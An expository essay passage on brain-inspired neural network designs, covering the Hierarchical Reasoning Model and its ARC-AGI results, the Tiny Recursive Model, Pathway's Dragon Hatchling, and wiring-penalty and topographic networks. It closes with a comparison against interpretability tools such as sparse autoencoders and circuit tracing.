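Training a recurrent network normally involves storing every intermediate state and working backwards through them all. This takes a lot of memory, and Wang and colleagues consider it biologically implausible. HRM's training works backwards only through the last update of each module. The justification for this one-step gradient assumes the states have reached a fixed point, where another update would leave them unchanged.

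Suppose the state is a single number z, the update is z ← 0.2z + θ, and θ is the weight that training adjusts. At the fixed point, z = θ ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25θ, so raising θ by 1 raises z by 1.25. The one-step gradient includes only θ's effect on the last update, which is 1, close enough to 1.25 to be useful. If the update were z ← 0.9z + θ, the true effect would be 10, but the one-step gradient would still be 1.

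Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) accept in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that the model's training method avoids one implausible feature of ordinary training, but point out that error signals must still pass from later layers to earlier ones within each module. They also note that diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, train in almost the same way. The method is therefore less distinctive than it first appears, and it does not require a brain-inspired design.

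An outer loop runs both modules repeatedly. After each pass during training, it compares the model's answer with the correct one, adjusts the weights and starts another pass from the final states of the previous one. A puzzle can go through up to 16 passes. Each pass has six module updates and each module has four layers, so a puzzle can go through up to 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers.

A halting signal estimates whether the model should stop or continue. Wang and colleagues liken it to the way people switch between quick and deliberate thinking. During training, the signal saves time by letting the model move on from puzzles it has already solved. Ge and colleagues found that in tests the released program almost always ignores the signal and runs every pass, and that running every pass also gave the best results.

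### Identifiers in place of examples

HRM's training data for ARC-AGI-1 came from 960 tasks. Of these, 400 were public training tasks and 160 came from ConceptARC, a similar collection. The other 400 were the tasks on which Wang and colleagues later tested the model. For those 400, they trained HRM on the example pairs but withheld the test answers.

The researchers also made about 1,000 altered copies of each task by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids. The figure of 1,000 training examples therefore leaves out nearly a million variants. For each test puzzle, the model attempted 1,000 altered versions, and the program reversed the alterations in the answers and submitted the two most common ones.

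HRM does not receive a task's examples when it solves the test grid. Its designers split each task into separate pairs and gave every altered version of the task an identifier. The model's input is one grid and a list of numbers that it has learned for that identifier. In the invented example, training would adjust the numbers for an identifier such as "task 12" until the model spread a coloured square along its row. For the test, the model would receive only the third grid and the numbers for task 12.

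### What ARC Prize found

Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 40.3 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 test tasks, a result ARC Prize gives as 41 per cent. HRM also solved 55 per cent of a set of extremely hard Sudokus and 74.5 per cent of a set of large mazes. The language models that Wang and colleagues tested scored zero on both sets.

In August 2025, ARC Prize checked the claim on tasks that were not public. HRM scored 32 per cent on 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, at $1.48 per task, and 2 per cent on 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model, but did not consider the second meaningful progress. It thought the drop from 41 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks to 32 per cent was on the high side of normal variation, and said that a model fitted only to the public tasks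 might have fallen to 10 per cent or less.

HRM's ability was real, but its advantage over larger models was less certain. Wang and colleagues had compared its score on public tasks with the 34.5 per cent that OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored on the official leaderboard. On hidden tasks, HRM scored slightly below that figure.

ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. The two models did equally well when each was limited to a single pass. This is close to a matched control, although HRM used more compute, which may account for some of the gap.

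Wang and colleagues had published a comparison that seemed to show the opposite. A plain transformer scored 21 per cent, about half of HRM's score. But by their own description, HRM added both the hierarchy and the adaptive number of passes to that transformer. When ARC Prize varied the number of passes separately, it mattered much more than the hierarchy. Allowing one refinement after the first answer raised the score by 13 points, and allowing up to eight passes doubled it.

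The extra passes helped most during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher on its first answer than a model trained with only one. ARC Prize also found that 300 altered copies of each task worked almost as well as 1,000, and 30 copies came within 4 per cent of the best result.

Other groups reached the same conclusion about the hierarchy. Ge and colleagues removed the slow module and doubled the fast one to eight layers. This version matched or slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku, and it trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found that an ordinary transformer run repeatedly on its own output was slightly better than HRM at solving whole Sudokus, while networks that did not refine their answers did much worse.

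ARC Prize notes that the outer loop resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier machine-learning design that also runs a transformer repeatedly and learns when to stop. The loop could also be credited to biology, since brains have feedback loops, but the features specific to HRM's account of the cortex, its two modules and their different speeds, contributed little.

### Why a new puzzle needs new training

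Unlike a person who has practised ARC-AGI puzzles, HRM cannot attempt a new one straight away. Its input includes an identifier for the task but not the examples that would reveal the rule, and the model has learned no numbers to represent a new identifier. Someone first has to add the new task's examples to the training data and train the model on them.

ARC Prize tested how much HRM had learned from other tasks by leaving them out of training. A model trained only on the examples from the 400 test tasks scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the model trained on all 960 tasks. HRM therefore kept about three-quarters of its score without the other 560. Training on the 400 tasks together may also have raised the score. ARC Prize guessed that a model trained separately on each task would score about 21 per cent.

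HRM generalises in a narrow sense, since it can learn a rule from two or three examples and apply it to a new grid. Training on a new task's examples is a legitimate way to solve it, and people have to study the examples too. But people bring a general skill to each new puzzle, while HRM seems to carry over much less from one rule to the next. In Hasson and colleagues' terms, every new rule requires extending the range of experience.

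HRM cannot attempt unfamiliar puzzles without more training because it takes a puzzle identifier as input instead of the puzzle's examples. The two-module design does not require this. HRM's designers told ARC Prize that earlier versions took the examples as input and worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but identifiers worked much better when data was scarce. HRM's data efficiency on ARC-AGI therefore depends partly on the use of identifiers.

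### A smaller model without the biology

In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, presented the Tiny Recursive Model, which drops the hierarchy and the arguments from neuroscience. It has one two-layer network and two states, the current answer y and the working notes z:

z ← net(x, y, z), six times

y ← net(y, z), once

The model repeats this sequence three times in each pass. Training backpropagates through all seven updates of the last repetition, so it does not need to assume that the model's states have reached a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau had noticed that HRM's states were still changing at the point where its designers assumed they had settled.

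| | HRM | Tiny Recursive Model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 27 million | 5 to 7 million |
| Hard Sudokus | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Large mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public tasks | 5.0% | 7.8% |

The best Sudoku score comes from a version without attention, which solved none of the mazes. The version that produced the other three scores solved 74.7 per cent of the Sudokus, still far more than HRM did.

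Restoring HRM's features made the model worse. With separate networks for the two states, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4 to 82.4 per cent. With the one-step gradient, it fell to 56.5 per cent, almost exactly HRM's level. Wang and colleagues had recommended that gradient partly because it was more biologically plausible, but it seems to have hurt performance more than any other feature of the design.

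*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's competition, lists the Tiny Recursive Model as the winner of the top paper award. But the model still uses puzzle identifiers, so it has the same difficulty with new tasks. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public copy that scored 40 per cent. When they replaced each identifier with a blank or random one and left the grids unchanged, it scored zero.

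They also found that voting over 1,000 altered versions accounted for 10.75 of the 40 points. The model reached most of its accuracy after the first step of recursion, scoring 38.25 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent after the fourth. Like HRM, it seems to benefit from repeated refinement mainly in training.

Retraining for new tasks can be fairly quick. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* describes a model entered in a 2025 competition that was first trained on 1,280 public tasks for more than 700,000 steps over two days. After another 12,500 steps on the competition's own tasks, it scored 6.67 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

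### Whether two speeds help

The Tiny Recursive Model still has something like a fast and a slow state, since it updates its notes six times for every update of its answer. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the two states, the Sudoku score fell to 71.9 per cent. The evidence is therefore stronger against HRM's modules than against updating states at different speeds.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, separated these ideas with a model that has a single state whose parts change at different rates:

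s ← (1 − a) × s + a × network output

If a is 1, that part of the state holds only the latest output. If a is 1/49, the latest output makes up about 2 per cent of it and the rest comes from earlier steps. Glass and colleagues spread the rates between these two values and took the answer only from the slower half. On Sudoku, the model scored:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| All parts replaced at every step | 55.0% |
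| All parts changing at one slower rate | 81.9% |
| A range of rates | 91.2% |

The range of rates added about 9 points over a single slow rate, which gives some support to the idea that timescales matter. But Glass and colleagues explain the benefit as protection against overfitting, where a network fits its training puzzles too closely. Their method has no separate planner, and they place it in a line of recurrent networks that work at several speeds.

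On ARC-AGI-1, their model scored 50.0 per cent, 5.4 points above the Tiny Recursive Model. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 8.3 per cent, half a point higher, a difference of less than one task out of 120. They also cite the Universal Reasoning Model, a plain transformer run in a loop, which scored 53.8 and 16.0 per cent with twice as many layers and twice as long in training. A spread of timescales is evidently not the only way to make a small looped network work well.

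### A resemblance to mouse cortex

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM's activity with a mouse's brain. In the mouse cortex, activity in higher areas varies in more independent directions than activity in lower areas. They measured this with the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If activity varies equally in three directions, the ratio is 9 ÷ 3 = 3. If the amounts are 8, 1 and 1, it is 100 ÷ 66, or about 1.5, because one direction dominates.

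After training on Sudoku, HRM's slow state had a participation ratio of 89.95, about 3 times the fast state's 30.22. The corresponding multiple in mouse cortex is about 2.25. In an untrained copy, the two states had nearly equal ratios, so the difference came from training. Wang and colleagues suggest that HRM has learned a principle of brain organisation, but acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

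There is a simpler explanation. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the slow state is just the model's current answer in another form. A hundred Sudokus have different answers, so a state that stores those answers has to vary in many ways. This would also explain why the slow state's participation ratio grew as Wang and colleagues included more puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model would make a good control, because it also stores answers and working notes separately, but its design isn't based on the cortex. If its two states differed in the same way, the match with the mouse would do little to explain why HRM works.

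### Ordinary models in late 2026

Large general-purpose models have since overtaken HRM on ARC-AGI by a wide margin. The figures below, except HRM's, come from the score table in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, August 2025 | 32% | 2% | – |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, October 2026 | 22.7% | 1.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
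| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Most of this progress on ARC-AGI-2 took less than a year. In December 2025, the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize scored 37.6 per cent. Smaller teams also improved quickly. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four open-source entries that run offline passed 85 per cent on private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in that year's competition. The best reached 91.25 per cent, compared with a top score of 24.03 per cent the year before.

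Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that that slightly older model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it saved. It scored 99.9 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. On 96 per cent of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. HRM turns one grid into another, so it could not play these games without a redesign.

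HRM has 27 million weights and was trained only on puzzles. Companies don't usually publish the size of their leading models, but DeepSeek R1, a language model from early 2025, has 671 billion weights, about 25,000 times as many. Language models also have far more training data, which may include many similar puzzles. Size alone does not guarantee a good result, though, since DeepSeek R1 scored only 15.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and Nemotron did worse than HRM.

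Ordinary models generalise clearly better than HRM because they can take a new task's examples in the prompt and answer without retraining. HRM is more efficient, but an ordinary transformer of the same size scored nearly as well on the same puzzles, so most of that efficiency comes from the training method, the altered copies of the puzzles and the narrow task.

Sapient Intelligence (2026) has since applied the design to language with HRM-Text, a model with a billion weights announced in May 2026. The company says the model is competitive in reasoning and general ability after training on as little as a thousandth of the tokens that leading models use. Because HRM-Text receives its instructions as text, it should not need puzzle identifiers.

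Sapient Intelligence's model card, *HRM-Text-1B*, describes the same two-speed design, trained from scratch on structured public datasets. The choice of data could explain part of the saving, and so could the training objective, which made a large difference in the BabyLM Challenge. To credit the architecture, Sapient would need to show that an ordinary transformer of the same size does worse after equally careful training on the same text.

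### Reasoning in hidden states

Language models usually work through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues call this "a crutch", because one wrong step can spoil the rest and because brains do not have to turn every thought into language. HRM instead reasons entirely in its hidden states, and the paper on Dragon Hatchling, another brain-inspired model, makes similar claims for reasoning without words. Reasoning this way may save time and training data, but it leaves no written steps for people to inspect.

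A model's written reasoning can leave out whatever decided its answer, but it still gives people something to check. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra described the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, which a person could compare with the game. The model also developed its own shorthand, and its higher score came from a setup that preserved reasoning outsiders could not read. HRM therefore differs from ordinary models in degree, and the best ordinary models may be getting harder to follow.

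HRM allows one kind of inspection, because its output layer can turn the hidden state into a draft answer at any step. Wang and colleagues studied these drafts and suggested that HRM explores several paths through a maze at once and solves Sudokus by trying possibilities and backtracking from dead ends. They did not claim to have identified its actual method.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, January 2026) is less favourable to HRM. Averaged over many Sudokus, the model's error falls smoothly from pass to pass, as it would if the model were improving its answer bit by bit. But on single puzzles, the error usually stays level for many passes and then drops suddenly to zero, or never drops.

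Ren and Liu traced this to false fixed points, which are states where the model settles on a wrong answer. HRM tends to move to the nearest fixed point, whether the answer there is right or wrong, and may stay there for many passes or for good. A simple count of broken Sudoku rules helps to show why:

conflicts = sum of (number of copies − 1) for every digit repeated in a row, column or box

A row with three 5s, for example, adds 2 to the total number of conflicts, and a correct solution has none. In one case that Ren and Liu examined, the wrong answer had fewer conflicts than the answers around it, so reaching the right answer meant passing through states with more conflicts. Ren and Liu do not claim that HRM calculates this total, but a process that kept reducing it would get stuck at the same wrong answer.

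HRM could fail even on a Sudoku with one empty square. When it solved a very easy puzzle, it kept the correct answer in later passes only about 75 per cent of the time, so the fixed-point assumption behind the one-step gradient was false for these puzzles. HRM had trained only on very hard Sudokus, which made easy ones a distribution shift, but people would not expect a solver of hard puzzles to fail on easy ones. Adding partly solved copies of the puzzles to the training data fixed the problem and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent.

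If HRM is guessing, more varied guesses should help. Ren and Liu therefore swapped the digits to make nine equivalent versions of each puzzle, used ten copies of the model saved at different points in training, and took a vote among the answers. Together with the partly solved puzzles, these changes raised accuracy to 96.9 per cent. The gain from swapping digits shows that HRM had not fully learned that the digits are interchangeable, even though it had trained on puzzles with swapped digits.

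This analysis partly meets the standard for interpretability, because studying the model's workings led to correct predictions. The success of voting is weak evidence that HRM guesses, since voting helps many kinds of model. The fix for failures on easy puzzles is better evidence, because it followed from a specific diagnosis. But knowing that HRM gets stuck is not enough to identify which calculations produced a particular wrong digit.

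Rodrigues and Kang looked for those calculations in September 2026. They first tested the labels "planner" and "worker" by altering each module's state. In Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution, and erasing it at the last step cut the share of correct squares by 26 points. In mazes, the fast state held much of the developing route. Replacing it with the fast state from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step onwards, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the end. The modules' roles therefore aren't fixed, so people can't rely on them when interpreting a new task.

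They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect information in the states. A probe reading the slow state could tell with about 88 per cent accuracy whether a square broke a Sudoku rule. But removing the direction of activity that the probe used did no more harm than removing a random direction, so there was no sign that HRM relied on the information in that form.

Finally, Rodrigues and Kang trained sparse autoencoders on HRM's activity and removed the 50 most active features. They compared the effect with that of removing 50 features chosen at random:

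| Task and measure | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct squares | −3.63 points | −3.40 points |
| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 points | −3.35 points |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colours | +1.27 points | +1.28 points |

None of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant. To test whether the one-step gradient caused this, Rodrigues and Kang also trained a version of HRM with ordinary backpropagation through all the steps within a pass. Removing features damaged that version much more, but removing the top 50 (−29.64 points) again had almost the same effect as removing a random 50 (−29.63).

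Most likely, HRM spreads its calculations over many features, so people would not be able to understand it by studying a short list of them. The result may also reflect how the features were ranked, because a highly active feature is not necessarily important. These tests cover only HRM, so they do not show that it is harder to interpret than an ordinary transformer trained on the same puzzles.

Rodrigues and Kang see one possible advantage in the hierarchy, which is that researchers can alter its two states separately. They can do the same with the Tiny Recursive Model's answer and notes, whose names describe what they hold without referring to the cortex.

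## Sparse and local networks built to be readable

Rodrigues and Kang looked for readable features in the finished Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with little success. Some designers instead make readability a goal from the start. They copy properties of the brain that might give each neuron or connection one recognisable job, such as having few neurons active at a time or keeping most connections short.

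### Why one neuron responds to many things

A network usually has to represent far more things than it has neurons. It can manage this by giving each thing its own pattern of activity across several neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose that two neurons have to represent cats, cars and bridges. Training could settle on these patterns:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
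| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bridge | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can check for each object by multiplying each neuron's activity by its value in that object's pattern and adding the results. If a picture contains only a cat, the sum is 1 for the cat and −0.5 for each of the other objects, so setting negative sums to zero leaves only the cat. The network works, but a person who studied neuron 1 alone would see its activity change for all three objects.

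If a car and a bridge appear together, their patterns add up to −1 and 0. The later layer then gets 0.5 for each, so it detects both at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when few of the things occur together. This is usually true of language, since a sentence mentions only a few of all possible topics.

The patterns in this example need negative numbers. If activity can only be zero or positive, multiplying two patterns neuron by neuron and adding the results gives zero only when the patterns share no active neurons. The network must then use different neurons for two things to keep them completely separate. This takes many more neurons, but if few are active at once, a person has less to examine. Positive and sparse activity doesn't guarantee readable neurons, though, because a neuron that is active 5 per cent of the time could still respond to both cats and tax law.

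Short wiring might help in another way, by encouraging neurons that work together to sit close together, where a person may be able to see them as a group. It doesn't limit what each neuron responds to.

### A language model with changing synapses

In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Pathway describe BDH, a language model that combines sparse, positive activity with a memory modelled on synapses, the connections between neurons.

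In its original form the model is a graph, meaning a set of neurons with connections between particular pairs. Training fixes the strength of some connections. Others change while the model reads, following a rule that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949: a connection gets stronger when activity in one neuron leads to activity in another. For the connection between neurons i and j, the rule is

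σ ← u × (σ + yᵢ × xⱼ)

where σ is the strength of the connection, yᵢ is the activity of the first neuron and xⱼ is the activity of the second just afterwards. The number u is slightly below 1 and makes old connections fade. Suppose u is 0.9 and σ is 0.5. If the first neuron's activity is 0.4 and the second's is 1, σ rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the two are not active together at the next step, it falls to 0.73.

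The changing connections are the model's short-term memory. For each piece of text, the model repeats four steps, typically eight times:

1. Active neurons send signals along the changing connections, which retrieves what the earlier text has associated with them.
2. The Hebbian rule updates those connections.
3. Fixed connections pass on the retrieved signals. Some excite and some inhibit, and a neuron responds only if it was already active and receives more excitation than inhibition.
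4. A second set of fixed connections activates more neurons, ready for the next round.

This memory is closer to an ordinary transformer than it sounds. Leaving out the fading, the connections hold the sum of all the earlier products of y and x. Sending the current activity x through them gives

retrieved signal = sum over earlier moments of (overlap between x and the earlier x) × the earlier y

The model therefore retrieves most from the past moments when its activity most resembled its current activity. Machine-learning researchers already knew this calculation as linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers. Kosowski and colleagues see the match as a link between transformers and brains, and it may help neuroscientists think about short-term memory. But an engineer could also have designed the same memory without knowing about synapses.

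### The version that Pathway trained

The smallest model in Pathway's main comparison has 32,768 neurons, which allows more than a billion connections between pairs. Storing and updating all of these for every layer would be very expensive, so Kosowski and colleagues trained a compressed version called BDH-GPU. Each neuron has three lists of 256 weights, which gives

3 × 32,768 × 256 ≈ 25 million weights

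The neurons in this version add their signals to a shared list of 256 numbers, which every neuron reads, instead of having separate connections to one another. Kosowski and colleagues compare this to communicating by radio rather than by wire.

Researchers can calculate from the weights how strongly each neuron would affect every other, and draw a graph of the strongest links. In one part of a trained model with 8,192 neurons, 46,820 links passed the threshold, less than 0.1 per cent of the possible number. The neurons formed clearer clusters than those in random networks. This structure is interesting because the model wasn't trained to produce it, but a researcher has to choose a threshold to see it. The model also uses all the weaker links when it produces text.

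BDH-GPU learns its permanent weights by backpropagation, and the Hebbian rule applies only to the memory that the model builds up while reading. When Kosowski and colleagues stopped error signals from travelling back through earlier text during training, the model still learned some language but lost the ability to match concepts between languages when translating.

The main comparison was between BDH-GPU and GPT-2-style transformers, trained at six sizes from 25 million to 800 million weights. All the models learned to predict and translate European Parliament debates in English, Polish and Czech, one byte (roughly one letter) at a time. A variant of BDH-GPU matched the transformer at every size. This variant also had extra gates taken from another language-model design and combined predictions from all its layers, so its performance cannot be attributed to the biological features alone.

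The result matters for interpretability because a readable model is of little use if it performs much worse. At these sizes, Dragon Hatchling seems to lose little or no accuracy. The comparison does not show whether this holds for models hundreds of times larger, which are the ones people most need to understand.

About 5 per cent of BDH-GPU's neurons were active at a time, although training did not penalise activity. The share was lower when the text was more predictable. In one test, a model with 65,536 neurons processed a random eight-letter word eight times in a row. In the second layer, between 4 and 7.5 per cent of neurons were active while the word was new, and about 2.5 per cent were active during the repetitions. A person could use this share to see when the input is unexpected, without knowing what any neuron represents.

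Five per cent is still more than 1,600 neurons in the smallest model, too many to interpret one by one. Kosowski and colleagues attribute the sparse activity largely to the large number of neurons, linear attention and setting negative values to zero. Ordinary transformers can also have sparse activity. Kosowski and colleagues cite the Spark Transformer, which keeps about 8 per cent of its neurons active by selecting the largest values.

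### The currency synapse

Kosowski and colleagues claim that single synapses in Dragon Hatchling track single concepts. To test this, they trained a model with 49,152 neurons to translate between English and Spanish, French or Portuguese. They then reconstructed the changing connections in one part of its fifth layer and searched for any whose strength distinguished sentences about a concept from other sentences.

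For example, one connection became stronger when the text mentioned a currency, and another when it mentioned a country. The currency connection responded to both "British Pound" and "livre sterling", so it was not just detecting one spelling.

They tested the currency synapse more formally on 100 sentences written by ChatGPT, 50 about European currencies and 50 about European politics with no mention of currencies. Pairing every currency sentence with every politics sentence gives 2,500 pairs. The currency sentence produced the higher synapse value in the equivalent of 2,368 of them, or about 95 per cent. The chance of so large a difference arising by luck was less than 1 in 100 trillion.

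That is good evidence that this synapse responds to currencies, but much weaker evidence that the model as a whole is readable, because the researchers chose the synapse from more than a hundred million possible connections. If only one connection in a million followed a recognisable concept, a search would still find over a hundred good examples, while the rest remained unexplained. A random sample of active connections would give a better idea of how many follow a concept that people can name.

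The test also used an easy contrast. Showing that the synapse tracks only currencies would require testing it on sentences about banks, prices, trade and large numbers. To show that the model uses the synapse, the researchers would also need to remove it and check whether the model gets worse at translating currency names but not other words.

The most important missing control is the same search on a transformer. Kosowski and colleagues did not run it on any of their GPT-2-style models, which also have a great many internal quantities to choose from. If the search found an equally good currency detector there, the synapse would be little evidence that a brain-inspired design helps.

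In a separate experiment, Kosowski and colleagues tested whether neurons' roles are independent enough to combine models. They trained a model on English and Spanish, made two copies, and trained one further on French and the other on Portuguese. They then put the neurons of both copies side by side in one model, without further training. The combined model translated French and Portuguese into English almost as well as the separate models. When translating from English, it mixed the languages, producing phrases such as "C'está uma declaração clare". The partial success suggests that the neurons kept some of their roles, though the copies' shared early training must have made them easier to combine.

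### Tasks longer than the examples

Kosowski and colleagues call "generalizing over time", or continuing to work on tasks longer than those a model trained on, the main barrier to better reasoning models. They hope researchers will be able to predict a large BDH model's long-term behaviour from smaller and shorter tests because all its neurons follow the same rules, much as physicists predict the behaviour of a gas without following each molecule.

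So far this is mainly a research programme. The paper gives mathematical arguments about what the design can represent, but a guarantee about long reasoning remains an ultimate goal. The model has no fixed limit on the length of text it can read, but its memory has a fixed size. Kosowski and colleagues found that old signals had to fade, or their noise would overwhelm the memory.

A later model from the same company provides a more direct test. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 150 million weights for ARC-AGI puzzles. The model stores a puzzle's input examples in its changing memory, so it can attempt a new puzzle without the retraining that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model needs. It solved 29.5 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 test tasks, at a computed cost of $0.0007 each.

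Engdahl and colleagues also made new puzzles that became gradually longer. In one set, the model had to sort coloured bars by height after seeing examples with two to four bars.

| Bars to sort | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Nearly all |
| 6 | 29 of 36 |
| 7 | 8 of 24 |
| 8 | 1 of 24 |

The model did better on simpler rules. After seeing examples of one to three squares, it extended a line up to eight squares without a mistake in 48 attempts. When recognising nested frames, it managed four levels after examples of one to three, but got only 29 of 36 right with five.

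Engdahl and colleagues then gave the model one example at the full length. On a set of 24 outputs, its score for five levels of frames rose from 19 to 24. Its score for sorting eight bars rose from 0 to 13. The model could then do longer versions of the tasks that it had failed to work out from shorter examples. Hasson and colleagues would expect this pattern. The results usefully describe the model's limits, but they do not indicate that the brain-inspired design has solved generalisation over time.

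They also provide no comparison with a transformer trained on the same puzzles. Engdahl and colleagues call the design "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative". The exact update rules and full training recipe are proprietary. Pathway (2026) says that an independent evaluation reproduced the score. The evaluators, from Bielik AI and New York University, are co-authors of the paper and had no access to the model's weights, so they could confirm its answers but not check whether its synapses are readable.

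In March 2026, Pathway also said that a BDH model solved 97.4 per cent of about 250,000 extremely hard Sudoku puzzles, while leading language models solved none. The BDH figure comes from Pathway's internal data. The language model figure comes from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model paper and applies to models from early 2025 that had no special training on these puzzles. A fairer comparison would be with another small network trained on Sudoku, and Pathway's result is only half a percentage point above what Ren and Liu got from their improved version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

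### What outsiders have reproduced

Outsiders have trained Dragon Hatchling (BDH) using the code Pathway published for the basic version. In SlayerLab's *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines*, BDH made better predictions than a GPT-2-style transformer and three other designs at 25, 50 and 100 million weights. On one graphics card, the smallest BDH model reached a loss of 2.60, compared with 3.24 for the transformer. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next character, so lower is better.

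This settles little, because the models were trained for only 4,000 steps. None of the models in the replication got below a loss of 2.4, the figure Kosowski and colleagues give for a model that predicts each letter only from the one before it. The BDH model with 100 million weights also did worse than the one with 25 million, which suggests that the larger one had barely started to learn.

The same outsider later trained a BDH model with 25 million weights on Polish text for 10,000 steps. According to CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026), the model reached a loss of 1.41 and could write grammatically plausible sentences. The test included no transformer for comparison. According to the same write-up, Pathway's paper does not fully compare BDH's interpretability with what sparse autoencoders or methods that trace a network's calculations can offer.

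On the Hugging Face page for *The Dragon Hatchling*, a user reports adapting the design to images. It classified 79.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with about 74 per cent for a small vision transformer. Both are well below the roughly 95 per cent that Raj and Gandhi got from an ordinary ResNet-18 with longer training. These outside results support the claim that the architecture can learn, but they don't test whether people can understand it. In the same discussion, a reply that appears to come from Pathway says the company plans to release notebooks for the synapse experiments.

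### Short connections and maps

Dragon Hatchling's graph has no physical layout, whereas a real brain has to fit its wiring inside a skull. Long connections take up space and energy, and many neuroscientists think this is one reason why neurons that work together tend to sit together. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, turn this into a training method called brain-inspired modular training. They give every neuron a position and make long connections expensive:

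total penalty = task error + λ × sum of (length × size of weight)

where the sum covers every connection and λ sets how much the wiring counts. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 4 adds 2 to the sum. The same weight over a distance of 1 adds only 0.5. Training therefore removes connections that contribute little, starting with the long ones. It also swaps the positions of neurons from time to time if that shortens the wiring.

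One task is to calculate separate formulas that use different inputs. An ordinary network can learn this with connections running everywhere, so a drawing of it looks tangled. With the wiring penalty, the network separates into parts, and the drawing shows which inputs each formula uses. The formulas are known in advance, so it is easy to check that the parts match them.

The layout contributes less to this than it appears to in the drawing. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network calculates. If all the connections had the same length, the penalty would be a standard method of removing unnecessary weights, which engineers use without reference to brains. That method could produce the same separate parts, but scattered across the page. In that case, the distance term would mainly make the parts easier to notice, and software could do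 the same by rearranging the neurons after training.

A drawing also stops being helpful when a network has millions of neurons. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) instead tests the method with software that searches for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. This test is more useful for large models because people will need such software to study them anyway.

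Topographic networks use position in larger models. TopoNets, for images and language, and TopoLM, for language, place units on a surface and encourage neighbouring units to respond similarly. This produces maps a little like those in the cortex, with patches of units that respond more strongly to faces or verbs, for example. The maps can help neuroscientists study why the brain has such patches, and they give people a place to start when examining a network.

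Such a map shows where the network responds to verbs but not how it uses that information. A unit in the verb patch may also respond to other things, and its neighbours may respond to the same mixture. Removing the patch and measuring which abilities suffer would be more informative, but researchers can do the same with a group of units scattered through an ordinary network.

### Reading ordinary models

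Any network built to be readable has to compete with tools for reading networks that already exist. The sparse autoencoder is the best known of these. It takes a layer's activity x, turns it into a much longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild the original activity from them:

f = max(0, A × x + b)

rebuilt activity = B × f + c

Training adjusts the tables A and B and the lists b and c to reduce

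(difference between x and the rebuilt activity)² + λ × sum of the features

The second term keeps most features at zero. In the example with two neurons, a sparse autoencoder could learn three features, one each for cats, cars and bridges. The features are sparse and never negative, like the activity of Dragon Hatchling's neurons, but the autoencoder adds these properties after the original model has been trained, so that model loses no accuracy.

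But the rebuilt activity never quite matches the original, and the missing part may matter. The features also depend on how many the researcher asks for. In a longer list, one feature for animals may split into separate features for cats and dogs. And a model doesn't necessarily rely on a feature that people can name, as the feature tests on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model showed.

Researchers use circuit tracing to study how features affect one another. They replace parts of a model with a more readable approximation, then draw a graph of the features that led to a particular answer. Anthropic's researchers, who introduced this method for their Claude models in 2025, said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph covers one prompt and describes the approximation, which may not work the same way as the model.

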